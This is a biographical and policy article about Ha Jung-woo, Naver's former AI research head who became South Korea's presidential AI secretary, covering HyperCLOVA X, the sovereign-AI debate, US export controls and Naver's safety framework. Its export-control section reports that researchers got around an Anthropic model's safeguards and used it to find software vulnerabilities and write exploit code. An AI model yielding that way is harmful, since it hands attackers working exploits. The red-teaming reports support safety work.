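# Ha Jung-woo: from head of AI at Naver to South Korea's presidential AI secretary, 2023 to 2025

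## Ha Jung-woo's career at Naver and appointment as AI secretary

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who led artificial intelligence research at Naver, the country's largest internet company. In June 2025 he became the first senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning (the AI secretary). By then he was the best-known Korean advocate of "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build and run AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and companies. Ha left the post in April 2026 and returned to government that August as vice chair of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy (the AI council), which the president chairs.

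A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and companies bill users by the token. Developers mostly train and run such models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that come mainly from the American company Nvidia.

### Ten years at Naver

Naver grew up around a search portal. Its subsidiary Naver Cloud develops the company's AI models and sells access to them.

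Ha earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University, according to The Korea Times (2025). He worked at the IT services company Samsung SDS before Naver (김, 2026, *하정우 AI수석, 靑 떠난다…부산 북갑 출마 임박*). In 2015 he joined Naver Labs, a research arm of the company, as a staff research scientist. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*, he led Clova AI Research for three years from 2017, and in October 2020 he took over Naver AI Lab, which handled medium- and long-term research. He then headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center and, from January 2024, also headed Naver's Future AI Center, whose work included AI safety.

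His two later jobs involved more strategy. SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, a conference biography from when he held both, describes him as in charge of long-term research and "global AI ecosystem strategy". He also remained active in academia. The biography credits him with more than 40 papers at leading AI conferences in five years, seats on the organising committees of two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, and an adjunct post at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

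### HyperCLOVA X

Naver launched HyperCLOVA X, its family of large language models, in August 2023. An earlier model, HyperCLOVA, dates from 2021. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) presents it as a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, with 82 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a training corpus of 560 billion tokens, most of them Korean.

Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team (2024), in *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, described how it built the successor. Naver gave no parameter count for either the larger model, HCX-L, or the lighter one, HCX-S. The pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns to predict what comes next, was one-third Korean, one-third multilingual text (mostly English, with some Japanese, German and French) and one-third program code. The Korean share was the distinctive choice, since developers of English-centred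 models also use a great deal of English and code. The team removed repetitive or very short documents, those heavy with hate speech or advertising, and personal details such as phone numbers.

Naver also trained its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Korean forms words by attaching particles and endings to a core, and a tokenizer that ignores this structure tends to break words into many small fragments. Naver's tokenizer accounts for these word parts and has a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces. On a sample of Korean web documents, it needed an average of 676 tokens per document, against 1,420 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 2,079 for that of Meta's first Llama model. Using fewer tokens requires less computation and lets more text fit into the model's context window. The advantage did not extend to English, where results were about even, or to code, where GPT-4's tokenizer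 was more compact. A foreign company could also close much of the gap without building a Korean model. Google's Gemma, with a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces, averaged 1,019 tokens on the same Korean documents.

After pretraining, the team first trained the models to imitate good answers written by people. It then trained a separate "reward model" on human rankings of answers and used reinforcement learning to push HyperCLOVA X towards answers that scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. Testers also attacked the models with prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. In one set of 305 attack dialogues, they succeeded 7.4% of the time against HCX-L, the more capable model, and 5.9% of the time against HCX-S.

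The main results compare HCX-L with open models. The table includes two of them, Meta's largest Llama 2 model and EEVE, a much smaller model adapted to Korean. All scores are percentages from the HyperCLOVA X team.

| Test | Language | HCX-L | EEVE (10.8 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | Korean | 53.4 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| HAE-RAE Bench | Korean | 84.1 | 73.3 | 57.8 |
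| KoBigBench | Korean | 78.7 | 63.7 | 48.7 |
| MMLU | English | 68.0 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | English | 53.5 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| AGIEval | English | 53.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |

KMMLU consists of 35,030 expert-level multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects. HAE-RAE Bench covers Korean vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading. HCX-L leads EEVE by 12 points on the average of the three Korean tests. One of them, KoBigBench, is Naver's own, but the lead is still about 10 points without it. HCX-L and Llama 2 tied in English, but HCX-L scored lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions collected from English-speaking internet users (63.6% against 75.6%). The team attributed this to the model's limited knowledge of Western culture.

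GPT-4, the strongest model on the team's list of baselines, is missing from these results. It does appear in a translation test, where HCX-L beat it from English into Korean and lost to it from Korean into Chinese. The closest rival in Korean, EEVE, was descended from a model by the French company Mistral, while Polyglot-Ko, an open model trained on Korean from the start, averaged only 27% on the Korean tests. Polyglot-Ko was an older and weaker design, so this does little to settle whether a country should adapt foreign models or train its own, but it does show that adaptation already worked fairly well in early 2024.

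Korean newspapers routinely credit Ha with all this. The Korea Times wrote that he led the development and commercialisation of Naver's Korean language model, and Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon* that he "spearheaded" HyperCLOVA X. The technical report gives him a more modest credit. It lists Nako Sung as project director, other people as leads for research, engineering, safety and product, and Ha as one of three advisers, alongside Kyunghyun Cho and Joonsuk Park. Ha also co-wrote a 2017 paper on NSML, the in-house computing platform on which the team trained its models. Author credits don't fully reflect who managed a project, and Ha, who ran AI innovation at Naver Cloud, may have had a good deal of say over this one without being listed as its director. But the firm evidence shows only that he was an adviser and senior manager who had helped to build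 the tools, not that he directed the work day to day.

Naver has since released newer HyperCLOVA X models than those scored above. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) introduced a model that reasons at length before it answers. In January 2026, Naver followed it with the models described in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the second of which handles images and sound as well as text. In June, it unveiled a 4-billion-parameter model for military uses such as drones and tactical vehicles, according to 강 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개…"국방 환경 최적화"*.

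Naver was developing a much bigger model at the same time. 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported a HyperCLOVA X of about 500 billion parameters, which Naver meant to compete with the widely used Chinese models in the second half of 2026 by getting more performance out of each token. 이 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, reported that by the end of October Naver was still improving HyperCLOVA X, but was also building specialised AI for defence, security and manufacturing and researching "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. Naver has also worked more closely with Nvidia. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대*, reported on 9 November that Naver Cloud shares training data with the group of companies developing Nvidia's open Nemotron models and uses Nemotron training techniques in HyperCLOVA X. Naver's flagship home-grown model therefore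 now relies on American training techniques as well as American chips.

### A familiar face in government

Before joining the liberal administration, Ha had advised its conservative predecessor, the government of Yoon Suk Yeol. From 2022 to 2025 he chaired the AI-Data Division of the presidential Digital Platform Government Committee, according to the US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave for Stanford University. He also ran the committee's task force on large-scale AI for the public sector.

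He also held roles that were closer to lobbying. He sat on a science ministry committee, co-chaired the AI Future Forum, and was a co-representative of a scientists' association and head of its AI policy institute. Asia Business Daily reported that he called on the association's behalf for a government ministry devoted to AI and digital innovation.

Ha spoke regularly at seminars, forums and lectures hosted by the government and the National Assembly, sometimes at more than 40 events in a month, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper reported that a minister-level official introduced him at a 2024 conference as even cooler than the film star of the same name, then explained that one has to pay such compliments to get hard work out of somebody. People in the industry came to regard Ha as their spokesman, and he had a reputation for criticising the government in front of its officials.

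### The appointment of June 2025

President Lee Jae-myung took office in early June 2025 with a pledge to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. On 6 June, Lee's third day in office, chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik announced a reorganisation of the presidential office that created the new AI post. Bizhankook's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Policy Chief Kim Yong-beom and Senior Secretaries* lists the post's tasks as fostering the AI industry, advancing high technology, and dealing with population issues and the climate crisis. Kang named Ha to the post on 15 June.

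The job covered more than AI. Son (2025), in *South Korean president Lee Jae-myung names deputy national security, AI advisers*, described its field as nationwide AI adoption, science and technology, population planning and climate change. The Korea Times noted that Ha was the first senior secretary with a mandate for AI infrastructure investment and policy, and that he reported to the president's chief of staff for policy. The chief of staff was Kim Yong-beom, a former vice finance minister.

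The AI secretary has a coordinating role and commands no ministry. The science ministry runs most AI programmes. The secretary works close to the president and chairs a council of the ministries' chief AI officers, who hold vice-ministerial rank, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's official AI action plan. In an interview with 최 and 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] 하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*, Ha later called the office "clearly a staff organisation" that plans important national projects and then helps the ministries carry them out. This limits how much of the government's record can be attributed to the secretary.

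When Kang, the chief of staff, announced the appointment, he explained why President Lee wanted Ha. He called Ha "a pioneering figure advocating for Sovereign AI", in the English version published in AI Matters' *South Korea Appoints Naver's Ha Jung-woo as First AI Policy Chief*. He also praised Ha's idea of a virtuous cycle, in which the state supports companies and the companies share what they achieve. Kang added that Lee believed the country would catch up faster if it gave authority and responsibility to an expert who knows the field.

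Industry welcomed Ha's appointment. One insider told Asia Business Daily that Ha had commercialised AI in the private sector and knew exactly where government policy stalled. Another credited him with putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda and hoped the government would now listen more to companies. Both spoke anonymously and came from the sector that stood to gain from the appointment.

Eight days later, on 23 June, Lee nominated a second company researcher, Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister. Bae took office in July. He had led the development of LG's Exaone, a rival Korean language model, and he too wanted the country to have its own foundation model. Hwang Yong-sik, a business professor at Sejong University, told Ahn (2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*) that the choices reflected a growing recognition that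 the public sector could not develop AI alone. Asia Business Daily reported some early doubts about whether the two men could command large organisations and whether too much attention to sovereign AI would lead to the neglect of other areas. People also complained about the number of Naver people in the new government.

Ha held the post for a little over ten months. His later moves were:

- **27 April 2026:** Ha offers his resignation in order to stand in a parliamentary by-election in Busan, as 김 reported that evening.
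- **3 June 2026:** He loses the by-election, and concedes the next morning, according to 김 (2026), in *하정우 "한동훈 후보 축하…결과 겸허히 받아들인다" 패배 승복*.
- **30 August 2026:** The president's office names Ha vice chair of the AI council and picks the lawmaker Lee Hae-min as the new AI secretary. Kang cites Ha's expertise and his part in launching the council, 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, reported.

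## Why Ha wants South Korea to build its own AI models, and who disagrees

"Sovereign AI" has several meanings in Ha's speeches and Naver's own texts, and much of the Korean argument depends on which one people mean. *Why Naver, Nvidia are teaming up for 'sovereign AI'* (Jie, 2024) uses the usual one, a nation's ability to build AI with its own resources. Naver Cloud used a less demanding definition in *HyperCLOVA X*, an essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, which says a country or company has sovereign AI if its infrastructure and model let it fully own and control its data. Ha's definition at a National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024 was broader than either. He said the concept also covers preserving national identity and diversity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*.

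A Korean hospital could run a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. The hospital would control its data and so meet Naver Cloud's definition, but South Korea would not have built anything. Companies also disagree about what sovereignty entails (Lee, 2025, *South Korea bets big on AI sovereignty*), including how much foreign technology a sovereign model may contain. Naver Cloud later admitted that its own "sovereign" model used an image-processing component from China's Alibaba (Lee, 2026, *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*).

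### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Ha warned against depending on American AI companies at a business forum in Seoul on 17 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. He said Koreans had faced a higher "app toll", his term for app-store fees, once Google dominated the app market. The Asia Business Daily (2023) reported that he doubted American companies would keep offering good generative AI once they had won the market. He added that even a national government would struggle to manage companies the country depended on.

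Two months later Ha and the AI researcher Han Sang-ki published *AI War*, a book-length conversation. Excerpts on a bookseller's page, Librairie Coréenne's *AI war*, predict that chatbots connected to other services will absorb personal data, and that the world will divide into countries with very large models and countries without them.

The AI market is not yet as concentrated as the app market. Android and iOS dominate phones, but a company that dislikes one AI supplier's prices can choose from many others, whose prices vary widely. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), a study of Indian languages, found that the same English text cost 16 times as much to process with OpenAI's GPT-4o as with the Indian model Sarvam 105B. Ha's prediction of a toll remains untested because it depends on a dominance that no AI supplier has achieved.

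His worry about quality and continuity is better supported. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained in an early 2026 column for Herald Business that OpenAI had discontinued GPT-4o without proper notice and disrupted its customers' work. But Hickok recommended open models rather than a Korean rival to OpenAI.

### The extra cost of Korean

At the same 2023 forum, Ha said that using an English-based model in Korean cost 4.5 times more. The figure probably came from an experiment that Naver Cloud cites in its Futurium essay, in which processing Korean with GPT-4 cost 347% more than processing English, or 4.47 times as much.

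Korean costs more because a tokenizer with a mostly English vocabulary splits it into more tokens. By Ha's figure, a text that takes 1,000 tokens in English takes about 4,500 in Korean. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the English version would cost 1 cent and the Korean version 4.5 cents.

Ha's number was high even for its time. *Korean Penalty of Large Language Models Derived by the Tokenizer* (Moon and So, 2024) compared matching Korean and English sentences on four tokenizers, including GPT-4's, and found that Korean needed up to three times as many tokens. OpenAI then introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, which cut Korean token counts by a factor of 1.7, according to the blogger Yao Lirong. In a small test by Mason AI Lab on six kinds of text, Korean needed about 2.0 times as many tokens as English on that tokenizer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages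 That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) noted in November that OpenAI's current models still use the GPT-4o tokenizer. At a ratio of 2.0, the 1,000-token text now becomes about 2,000 tokens in Korean and costs 2 cents.

Korean developers can remove only some of what is left. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes adding about 19,000 Korean pieces to OpenAI's tokenizer. Each token then held 12.6% more Korean text, which would cut the 2,000 tokens to about 1,780. *CHERRY* (2026), a report on another Korean model, gives a similar advantage of 9.2% over Google's Gemma 4. In 2024, Naver's tokenizer needed fewer than half as many tokens as GPT-4's on Naver's sample of web documents. If OpenAI's 1.7-fold cut also holds for that sample, Naver's tokenizer now needs only about a fifth fewer tokens than OpenAI's.

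Ha was right that a global supplier has to divide a limited tokenizer vocabulary among many languages. When Arimbur and colleagues retrained their tokenizer with more text from the languages in which it lagged behind OpenAI's, it overtook OpenAI's in 33 languages but fell behind in eight others, including Korean. But a twofold token penalty is small compared with a 16-fold difference in price between models, so the cost argument, which was reasonable in 2023, is now weak. A Korean customer who wants to save money should first look for a cheaper model, wherever it comes from.

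### Whose values a model carries

In *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (Yoo, 2024), Ha says that AI is "basically a projection of certain values", which depend on where the training data originates. Ha's lecture slides from April 2024 show this as a loop. A model trained mainly on English-language culture keeps showing Koreans content that reflects that culture's slant. They absorb it and write text with the same slant, which developers collect to train the next model. Ha's example is the sea between Korea and Japan, which Koreans call the East Sea and a foreign model may call the Sea of Japan. The slides present sovereign AI as a defence against cultural dependence, as well as technological and economic dependence.

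Naver's evidence is mostly about knowledge. In its published scores, HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 by 70.7 to 38.6 on a test of Korean common knowledge and by 84.1 to 68.2 on HAE-RAE Bench. The two scored about the same on the Korea-specific questions in KMMLU (55.2 and 54.9). These are a seller's figures for 2024-generation models, and a model can answer questions about Korean history correctly without reflecting Korean values. Naver Cloud's essay also fails to separate knowledge from values. It criticizes ChatGPT for making up a story when asked why the 15th-century King Sejong threw a MacBook, instead of rejecting the question. That is a factual failure, which a foreign developer could fix with better training.

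The East Sea is a better example, because a developer has to choose between two countries' names for the same sea. It shows why Koreans might want a say in how a model answers. Ha's slides don't measure the rest of the loop, in which foreign models gradually change what Koreans write.

### A contest between nations, and a product to export

By 2024 Ha was presenting AI as a matter of national security. At the July seminar he said that competition between companies had become a contest between nations since late 2023. He pointed to France, whose start-up Mistral AI was gaining influence in Africa. Mistral extended France's reach even to South Korea, where EEVE's developers built on a Mistral model. But this makes it an awkward example for Ha, because adapting someone else's model is what his critics recommend.

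Ha's second book with Han, *AI War 2.0*, appeared on 30 June 2025, two weeks after Ha was appointed AI secretary. Librairie Coréenne's *AI War 2.0* quotes Ha's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within three to five years, and that a country which secured it on its own would be more powerful than a nuclear-armed state. The book describes the final stage of AGI as AI that can replace an entire organisation. If that forecast is right, a model that merely handles Korean well gives the country little protection. South Korea would need one at or near the frontier, the level of the world's most capable models, which is a far more expensive goal than the cost and values arguments require.

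The most commercial of the five arguments was about exports. *AI War* describes the Middle East as a market where relations with the United States are ambiguous and Chinese companies are eager to sell, so Korean firms need to offer something that neither country can easily provide. In his April 2024 slides, Ha promoted "going global with sovereign AI". That August he told Yoo that Naver's range, from cloud services to custom-built AI, had already helped it win contracts in countries such as Saudi Arabia that feared depending too much on American or Chinese technology.

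Such contracts show real demand, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument about values. As Hickok pointed out, foreign users can object to a Korean model's slant just as Koreans object to an American model's. Naver's best answer is that it builds each customer their own system, but then it is exporting engineering skill more than a Korean model. Naver also can't promise independence from Washington while it relies on American chips. In a slide on the international market, Ha asked whether controls on GPU exports would get in the way.

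### Money and people

Ha thought that South Korea was wasting a head start. *AI War* ranked the country between sixth and tenth in AI overall, but second or third in very large models, since only the United States, China, South Korea and Israel had any. It ranked that high because it had built such models early, and other countries could catch up. By August 2024 Ha was telling Yoo that South Korea was about to lose the race among countries outside the United States and China. France, Germany, Japan and Canada were giving their industries direct and indirect support worth billions of dollars, while the South Korean state was hesitant or unable to invest directly and private investment was too small.

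The interview gives no amounts for individual countries, so the comparison is hard to check. *AI War* gives figures for Britain, which show how hard it is to estimate the cost of independence. The British government had announced £1 billion for public AI infrastructure, and a Labour Party think tank replied that avoiding dependence on the United States would cost £11 billion.

Ha also complained to Yoo that South Korea had started training programmes for researchers as early as 2019, but the people who came through them were leaving. *AI War 2.0* says that almost all the best doctoral graduates of Seoul National University and KAIST, a leading science university, go abroad, mainly to the United States. They find better pay, stronger colleagues and free use of GPUs there. The book's proposals include a national AI data centre, a national institute for superintelligence research and a ministry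 for AI.

"Almost all" is an insider's impression, not a statistic. But one of Ha's main critics, the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo, also says that South Korea used to attract its graduates back from abroad and now loses talent. Better pay and more GPUs might keep researchers at home whether they build new models or adapt existing ones, so this part of Ha's programme doesn't depend on his case for sovereign AI.

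### The case for using other countries' models

Ahn Cheol-soo, a former software entrepreneur in the conservative People Power Party, argued in July 2026 that South Korea has too little talent and capital to compete with the United States and China in general-purpose models (The Asia Business Daily, *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*, 2026). He said the country should use foreign and open-source models to build specialised services where it is already strong, such as manufacturing, health care and robotics. Koreans never developed their own DOS or Windows, but they used those systems to create a successful word processor, the V3 antivirus program, and the Naver and Daum portals.

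The analogy is a good one, partly because Ha's former employer is on the list. Ha draws the opposite lesson from what happened next, when Koreans built their businesses on foreign phone platforms and then paid app fees. Both accounts are true, because building on foreign platforms made South Korea richer but also exposed its companies to terms set by others. Ahn agrees that the country must keep core AI technology and knowledge, but he objects to concentrating national resources on a race to develop its own models.

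Other work is consistent with this view. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* argues that turning AI into national power now matters more than inventing better models, and that South Korea's chips and factories make it well suited to applying American inventions. The South Korean research institute ETRI compared national strategies and found that Britain and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing their AI ambitions by working more closely with foreign companies.

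Kim Young-jun, a vice president at SK Telecom, argued in a discussion that Ha chaired at the 2023 forum that developing expensive technology for a country of South Korea's size is not cost-effective. He said the government should therefore help companies expand abroad instead of trying to protect Korean-language data from big technology companies. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with 20 times as many users needs to recover only a twentieth as much from each. Ha's export plans are partly an answer to this problem. Both men wanted companies to sell abroad with government support, but Kim saw much less value in defending the home market.

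Hickok made the fullest case for open-weight models. Hickok wrote that they trailed the best proprietary models by about a year and that the gap was narrowing. A Korean organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data abroad, and no supplier can switch it off. South Korea could then train small models on its language, law and culture to supplement the foreign ones, at much lower cost. A full-size Korean rival would need new investment indefinitely, because a model that is competitive today soon falls behind. One part of the column deserves little weight because a wrong currency conversion makes the government's programme look hundreds of times more expensive than it is.

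Ha had already answered some of this in *AI War 2.0*, which complains that executives take "open source" too lightly. In traditional open-source software, the published code is the essential part. AI developers usually publish only the trained parameters and some code, so users can run and adapt the model but can't reproduce it. Developers can't recall a model once it has been downloaded, but it becomes outdated, and users depend on the developer to release the next one. This is a good reason for a country to keep people who know how to train models from scratch, but a weaker reason to spend heavily on matching every new release.

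Ha's employer, Naver, sold what he recommended. The cover of his April 2024 lecture slides lists his Naver jobs beside his government advisory posts. The lecture moves from the danger of cultural dependence to Naver's products, how customers can adopt them, and an appeal to business partners to protect "AI sovereignty" together. Nvidia, which promoted the idea with Naver, also stood to gain if every country wanted its own computing infrastructure. These interests don't make Ha wrong, but his 4.5-fold cost figure and the test scores behind the values argument both seem to have reached the public through Naver, and both look weaker on inspection.

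### Whether foreign models will stay available

Most of the disagreement is about whether South Koreans will be able to keep buying the best foreign models on acceptable terms. If so, Ahn's strategy is cheaper and probably better; otherwise, the country will need models of its own. Both sides argued largely from analogy until June 2026, when the US government cut off access to two models made by the American company Anthropic.

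Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

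Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the cause. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could do the same. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement entirely, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned the next day.

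"The smarter the AI, the more it will be subject to export controls," Ha told business leaders in July (박, 2026, *하정우, 낙선 후 'AI 전도사' 행보*). At his first press conference as vice chair of the AI council, on 31 August, he cited the control on Mythos 5 and said that such measures could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He also said that unequal access to the leading models could open gaps between countries' capabilities. Fable 5 would have been the better example for most Koreans, because hardly anyone had been allowed to use Mythos 5.

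The episode does strengthen Ha's case, because a Korean company can no longer assume that a paid subscription guarantees access. The order took effect at once and made no exception for allies, and the government relaxed it first for American organisations. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds and noted that the Commerce Department had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

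But the interruption lasted only 18 days, and Korean customers could use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's in the meantime. The control is a good reason to keep a backup within the country, and an open-weight model on Korean servers would be good enough for many purposes. The control would justify the cost of a Korean frontier model only if Washington withheld the best models for months or years, and if the Korean model were clearly better than the open models available by then.

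Ha's position has become more flexible. In July 2026 he called for global cooperation in which South Korea keeps control, and for heavy investment in core technology to give the country bargaining power. Ahn could accept much of that and still object to the cost. Under either strategy, the United States could still block South Korea's access to AI technology. South Korea would train its own frontier model largely on Nvidia's GPUs, and the United States was restricting exports of advanced AI chips long before it tried to restrict exports of a model.

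## Ha's views on AI safety and the AI Basic Act

Most of the dangers Ha cites in arguing for sovereign AI come from not having the technology, and he has said less about the dangers of the technology itself. He discussed those most fully in a May 2024 interview in The Asia Business Daily, *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, when he ran Naver's Future AI Center. He said that even before Naver released HyperCLOVA, the company saw it as "an extremely powerful double-edged sword" that could be very dangerous if mishandled. Naver therefore set up a red team, a group of staff who attack a model to find its faults.

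The red team has operated since 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. By August 2024 it was testing models in 14 areas, including hate speech, factual errors and copyright infringement, as NAVER (2024) explained on its Clova website. The Future AI Center reported directly to Naver's chief executive, and Ha had a team of about 100 people, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Its job was to advance AI technology and make it safer.

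Naver also gave technical advice on the report of a 39-member AI advisory body that the United Nations had launched in October 2023. Ha himself attended the video meetings. Naver also joined the safety working group of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that was developing shared safety tests.

Ha said in the interview that sensitive topics differ by country. He gave age, region and feminism as examples for South Korea, and race for the United States. This was his argument that models carry their makers' values, applied to safety. He wanted countries, companies and individuals to reach a consensus on all these issues, but did not explain how they could.

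### Korean data for safer answers

Ha had already worked on the problem as a researcher, when he wrote *SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) with 12 co-authors. *SQuARe* deals with sensitive questions that people ask in good faith about divisive issues, matters with a clear ethical norm, or the future, such as whether to invest in Samsung. An acceptable answer has to be harmless without being evasive. A model could reply to the Samsung question that share prices are hard to predict and investors should be careful.

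The team collected 18,566 Korean titles on sensitive issues, mostly from news sites and a government petition site. HyperCLOVA turned them into questions and wrote good and bad answers. Crowd workers then labelled the results, concentrating on answers that were hard for a classifier to judge. The dataset has 49,313 sensitive questions and 88,657 answers, of which 48% are acceptable. The workers often disagreed about acceptability, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

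The team trained a classifier on these labels and used it to select the answer most likely to be acceptable from eight that a model generated for each question. In human evaluations, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for GPT-3.

The Korean data clearly helped both models. But GPT-3 without the filter did almost as well as HyperCLOVA with it, even though the questions were Korean. OpenAI had trained that version of GPT-3 on human feedback, and Naver had not yet done the same with HyperCLOVA. Good safety training therefore mattered more here than having a Korean developer. Naver also published the dataset, so foreign companies can use it.

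Ha is the last of six authors on *KoSBi* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), the companion study on social bias. Its 34,214 examples each pair a sentence with the context before it, because a remark like "Yes, that is true" can be harmless or bigoted depending on what it answers. The examples concern 72 groups in 15 categories. Some of these categories, such as marital status and home region, attract more prejudice in South Korea than elsewhere.

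Classifiers trained on five older Korean datasets did little better than chance on KoSBi, scoring between 38 and 53 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, against 71 for the best classifier trained on KoSBi. The older datasets mostly contain open abuse, while KoSBi also includes politely expressed stereotypes. Filtering reduced biased output by an average of 16.47 percentage points across GPT-3 and two sizes of HyperCLOVA. These results are good evidence for Ha's view that safety data has to fit the society, although they concern offensive speech, not the more dangerous things a model might do.

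### Naver's AI Safety Framework

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*, a company policy dated 17 June 2024, covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species".

Naver planned to assess its most capable systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. It suggested estimating performance from the amount of computing used in training, so a model trained with six times as much computing as the last one would prompt an early review. But Naver did not specify what tests these reviews would use or what it would do if one found a danger.

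The rules on misuse were firmer. Naver would ask whether a system had a general purpose or a special one, such as work with biochemical materials, and how much it needed safeguards:

- A general system with little need for safeguards could launch, with monitoring afterwards.
- A general system with a high need had to wait until Naver had reduced the risk.
- A special-purpose system with little need could go only to authorised users.
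- A special-purpose system with a high need could not launch at all.

The Future AI Center discussed risks first, a working group decided which to take to the board, and the board's risk committee made the final decision.

Naver wrote in the English version that it takes loss of control "seriously", but it was more guarded in the Korean version. It wrote there that this risk does not rise steadily as systems improve, that some people think it could arise in advanced systems, and that the company would keep checking because society was concerned.

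Ha headed the Future AI Center, so he helped carry out the framework, but nothing in it is attributed to him personally. He has made no known public statement on loss of control or human extinction, which is striking given how soon he thinks AGI might arrive. However, he has given so many talks and interviews that one may exist. He chaired the May 2023 panel at which speakers dismissed a six-month pause in AI development, but those were the panellists' views.

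Naver replaced the framework on 7 July 2026, more than a year after Ha left the company. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) explains that checking each model alone is no longer enough because the company's services now combine several models.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | AI models and systems | Services built from them |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse | Harm to life and physical safety; economic harm; unjust discrimination |
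| Timing of checks | Every three months or after a sixfold gain, for loss of control; throughout a system's life, for misuse | Throughout a service's life, from planning to after launch |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not launch | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |

Naver still decides whether each service meets its safety standards, so it could presumably refuse to launch one. But it dropped loss of control as a focus, along with the quarterly reviews that checked for it, just as it was introducing agents that act on users' behalf and developing a model of about 500 billion parameters. The new focus suits a shopping assistant and ties Naver's strictest checks to the AI Basic Act's definition of high-impact AI.

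### Ha's advice on the law

At the National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024, Ha urged lawmakers to pass a basic AI law but prepare it carefully. Because that seemed likely to take a long time, he also wanted them to move quickly on two separate laws, one to promote the industry and one to improve public understanding of AI, The Asia Business Daily reported.

Twenty days later, Ha told Yoo that the government and parliament should put narrower laws like these first, rather than spend time and energy on a comprehensive one. He also warned against copying the EU's AI Act, because South Korea's social, legal and cultural situation was "completely different".

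Both times, Ha treated promotion and education as urgent. In July he saw the narrower laws as a way to avoid delay while lawmakers worked on the basic law, but by August he thought the basic law could wait. He may have decided that it would take too long. He did not reject safety rules in principle in either account, nor did he name any that he would accept.

The Assembly did not follow his August advice. On 26 December 2024 it passed the AI Basic Act, which combines promotion and regulation in one law.

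### What the AI Basic Act requires

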